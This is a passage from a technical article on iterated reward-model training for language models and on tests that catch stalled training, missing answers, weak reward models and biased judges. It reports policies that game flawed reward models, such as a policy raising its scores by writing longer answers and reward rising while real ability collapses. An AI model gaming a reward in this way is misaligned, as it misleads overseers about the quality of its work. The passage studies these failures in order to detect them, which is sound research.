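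The negative correlations may be misleading, because the artificial model contributes to them. Among the other five models, variance and accuracy on the initial policy's answers rose together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. The advantage of high variance also applies mainly to short training runs. With longer training against an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

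This matters for retraining because slow training can make the loop look as if it has converged. If the policy's answers all get similar scores, a round of PPO barely changes the policy, so the next batch of labels resembles the last one and refitting produces nearly the same reward model.

Training can also stall on mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When the model earned half a point for each constraint and one constraint was much easier than the other, it could end up learning only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach it both. The half-point reward never ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

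Benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality better when the policy doesn't change much. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four for most of its 1,865 prompts. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked from sets of 16. Picking one answer from 16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as common as it was, so the chosen answers stay close to the kind the original model writes.

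PPO can move the policy much further, and the benchmark predicted its results less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores were associated with worse policies, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even for the top-scoring reward models. It also dropped when the two had trained on different sets of prompts. The results use the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still count as a success.

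In work from 2026, reward model accuracy still predicts policy quality poorly. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four language models and found that even their improved accuracy measures correlated only weakly with the gain in true reward (below 0.4), and sometimes negatively. In *R-Align* (2026), two language models that scored similarly on preference benchmarks each provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

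These studies measure accuracy on different answers and evaluate the policies in different ways.

| Study | Answers used to measure the reward model | Measure of policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed test sets | Three other reward models |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | The initial policy's answers and, separately, a fixed dataset | A reward model treated as the truth |
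| Malik and colleagues | Answers from 20 other models or from people | Standard tests of ability |
| Shang and colleagues | A fixed dataset, in some versions weighted by the initial policy's probabilities | A reward model treated as the truth |
| *R-Align* | Public benchmarks | Standard tests of ability |
| Wolf and colleagues | The trained policy's own answers, but comparing only the spread of scores | The 7-billion-parameter gold model |

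None of them measures pairwise accuracy on the finished policy's own answers, so most of their results concern the distribution shift that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes and that iterated RLHF is meant to fix. The case against relying on a stable reward model rests mainly on the proofs and small simulations, and on separate evidence for each cause.

### Tests for slow training and missing answers

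The simplest explanation to rule out is that training stopped too early. The developers can train the policy for longer against the same reward model, or restart it from the reference policy with a different random seed. If the policy's predicted reward rises well above the old level, the loop had stalled. The test needs no new labels but can use a lot of computing time. Each of Wolf and colleagues' four-round runs took about 35 hours on one data-centre GPU, even with small models. The test can miss a stall if every run gets stuck on the same mediocre answer.

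The developers can look for missing answers by collecting answers from other sources, such as the reference policy, earlier rounds, other companies' models or human experts. They pair each one with an answer from the current policy and ask the judge to choose. The warning sign is an outside answer that the judge prefers but the reward model scores lower. Errors on outside answers that everyone dislikes matter much less.

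In the three-answer example, a few dozen answers from the reference policy would include enough copies of C to expose the error.

The language-model experiments suggest that such errors are common. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a reward model trained only on the initial policy's answers ranked 66.0% of that policy's pairs correctly, but only 63.0% of pairs from the existing dataset. A second reward model, trained on pairs from that dataset for a quarter of the prompts and on the policy's pairs for the rest, ranked 65.6% of the policy's pairs and 73.2% of the dataset's pairs correctly. A developer who checked only the policy's own answers would have seen almost no difference between the two reward models.

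For a 95% chance of seeing a good answer that a source gives with probability p, the developers need about 3/p samples. That is 300 samples for an answer given 1% of the time, and 3 million for one given once in a million attempts. For rarer answers, they could train a temporary copy of the policy with a bonus for untested answers, as in the optimistic methods of Kumar and Becker's successors, and have the judge label what it writes. Neither approach will find an answer that no source or exploring policy ever gives.

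### Fitting a larger reward model

The developers can test whether the reward model is too simple by fitting a larger one to the same labels and comparing the two on held-out pairs from the current policy. In the figure-counting example, a reward model that could score each summary separately would lower the average log loss by 0.05. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.01, so the improvement would be easy to detect.

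A larger pretrained model may reach a lower loss because it learns more from the same number of labels, not because the smaller model lacked capacity. The developers can check this by fitting the smaller model to half of the labels and then to all of them. If the extra labels hardly help it but the larger model still predicts better, limited capacity is the more likely explanation.

They can then train a policy on each reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes in this way. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy scored higher on a style-corrected chat benchmark. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition was also about 3% higher, though coding results barely changed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, 160-million-parameter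 reward models consistently led to higher gold scores than 70-million-parameter ones.

The test needs no new labels, so it usually takes few resources unless it includes training another policy. It misses errors that extra capacity can't fix, such as those that occur when the policy always gives the same answer or when neither reward model has access to the article.

### Relabelling with a better-informed judge

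Testing for judge bias requires someone who can notice what the usual judge misses, such as an engineer who runs the program on difficult inputs. The engineer relabels a sample of the pairs that the usual judge has labelled. In the two-program example, an engineer who notices the crashes would agree with the usual judge on only 32% of the pairs that contain both programs. The baseline for comparison is 61%, the rate at which two of the usual judges would agree with each other on those pairs, because judges who choose partly at random will often disagree even if they have the same preferences.

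The developers should also have the engineer compare programs from the trained policy with programs from the reference policy. The usual judge prefers the trained policy's program in 59% of these comparisons, but the engineer prefers it in only 35%. A hundred comparisons would usually be enough to show that training had made the policy worse by the engineer's standard. Relabelling only pairs of the trained policy's own programs might miss this, since those programs may all have the same fault.

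This is probably the most expensive test per label, because careful checking takes time. The better-informed judge can still miss faults, as the programmers did in the study by Wen and colleagues. This judge may also share the usual judge's preferences or overlook the same faults, in which case the two will agree and the bias will remain hidden. For some tasks, an automatic check of the outcome can replace the second judge.

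### Tracking narrowing over rounds

Narrowing is easiest to see as a trend, so the developers need to start measuring it in the first round. They can record how often two answers to the same prompt have the same meaning, how often the policy refuses, and how often two judges agree on a pair. If judges split 60–40, two of them agree 52% of the time, and if they split 95–5, two agree 90.5% of the time. If log loss falls as agreement rises, that may mean only that the pairs have become easier.

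Keeping a fixed set of old pairs helps show whether the reward model has improved or the dataset has become easier. In the contract example, the reward model that underrates the analysis has a log loss of 0.199 on its own policy's answers, the lowest possible. On pairs from the reference policy, half of which contain an analysis, its loss is 3.1, while the lowest possible is 0.44. A reward model that had improved would do well on both.

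Most of this monitoring takes little work, apart from the second label on some pairs and occasional checks that the software is grouping similar answers correctly. But it can't show whether the policy has lost anything valuable. A summariser may have stopped paraphrasing because its paraphrases contained mistakes, or because its judges found copied sentences quicker to check. To find out which, the developers can pair paraphrases from an earlier policy with the current policy's extracts and ask a judge who has read the whole article to choose between them.
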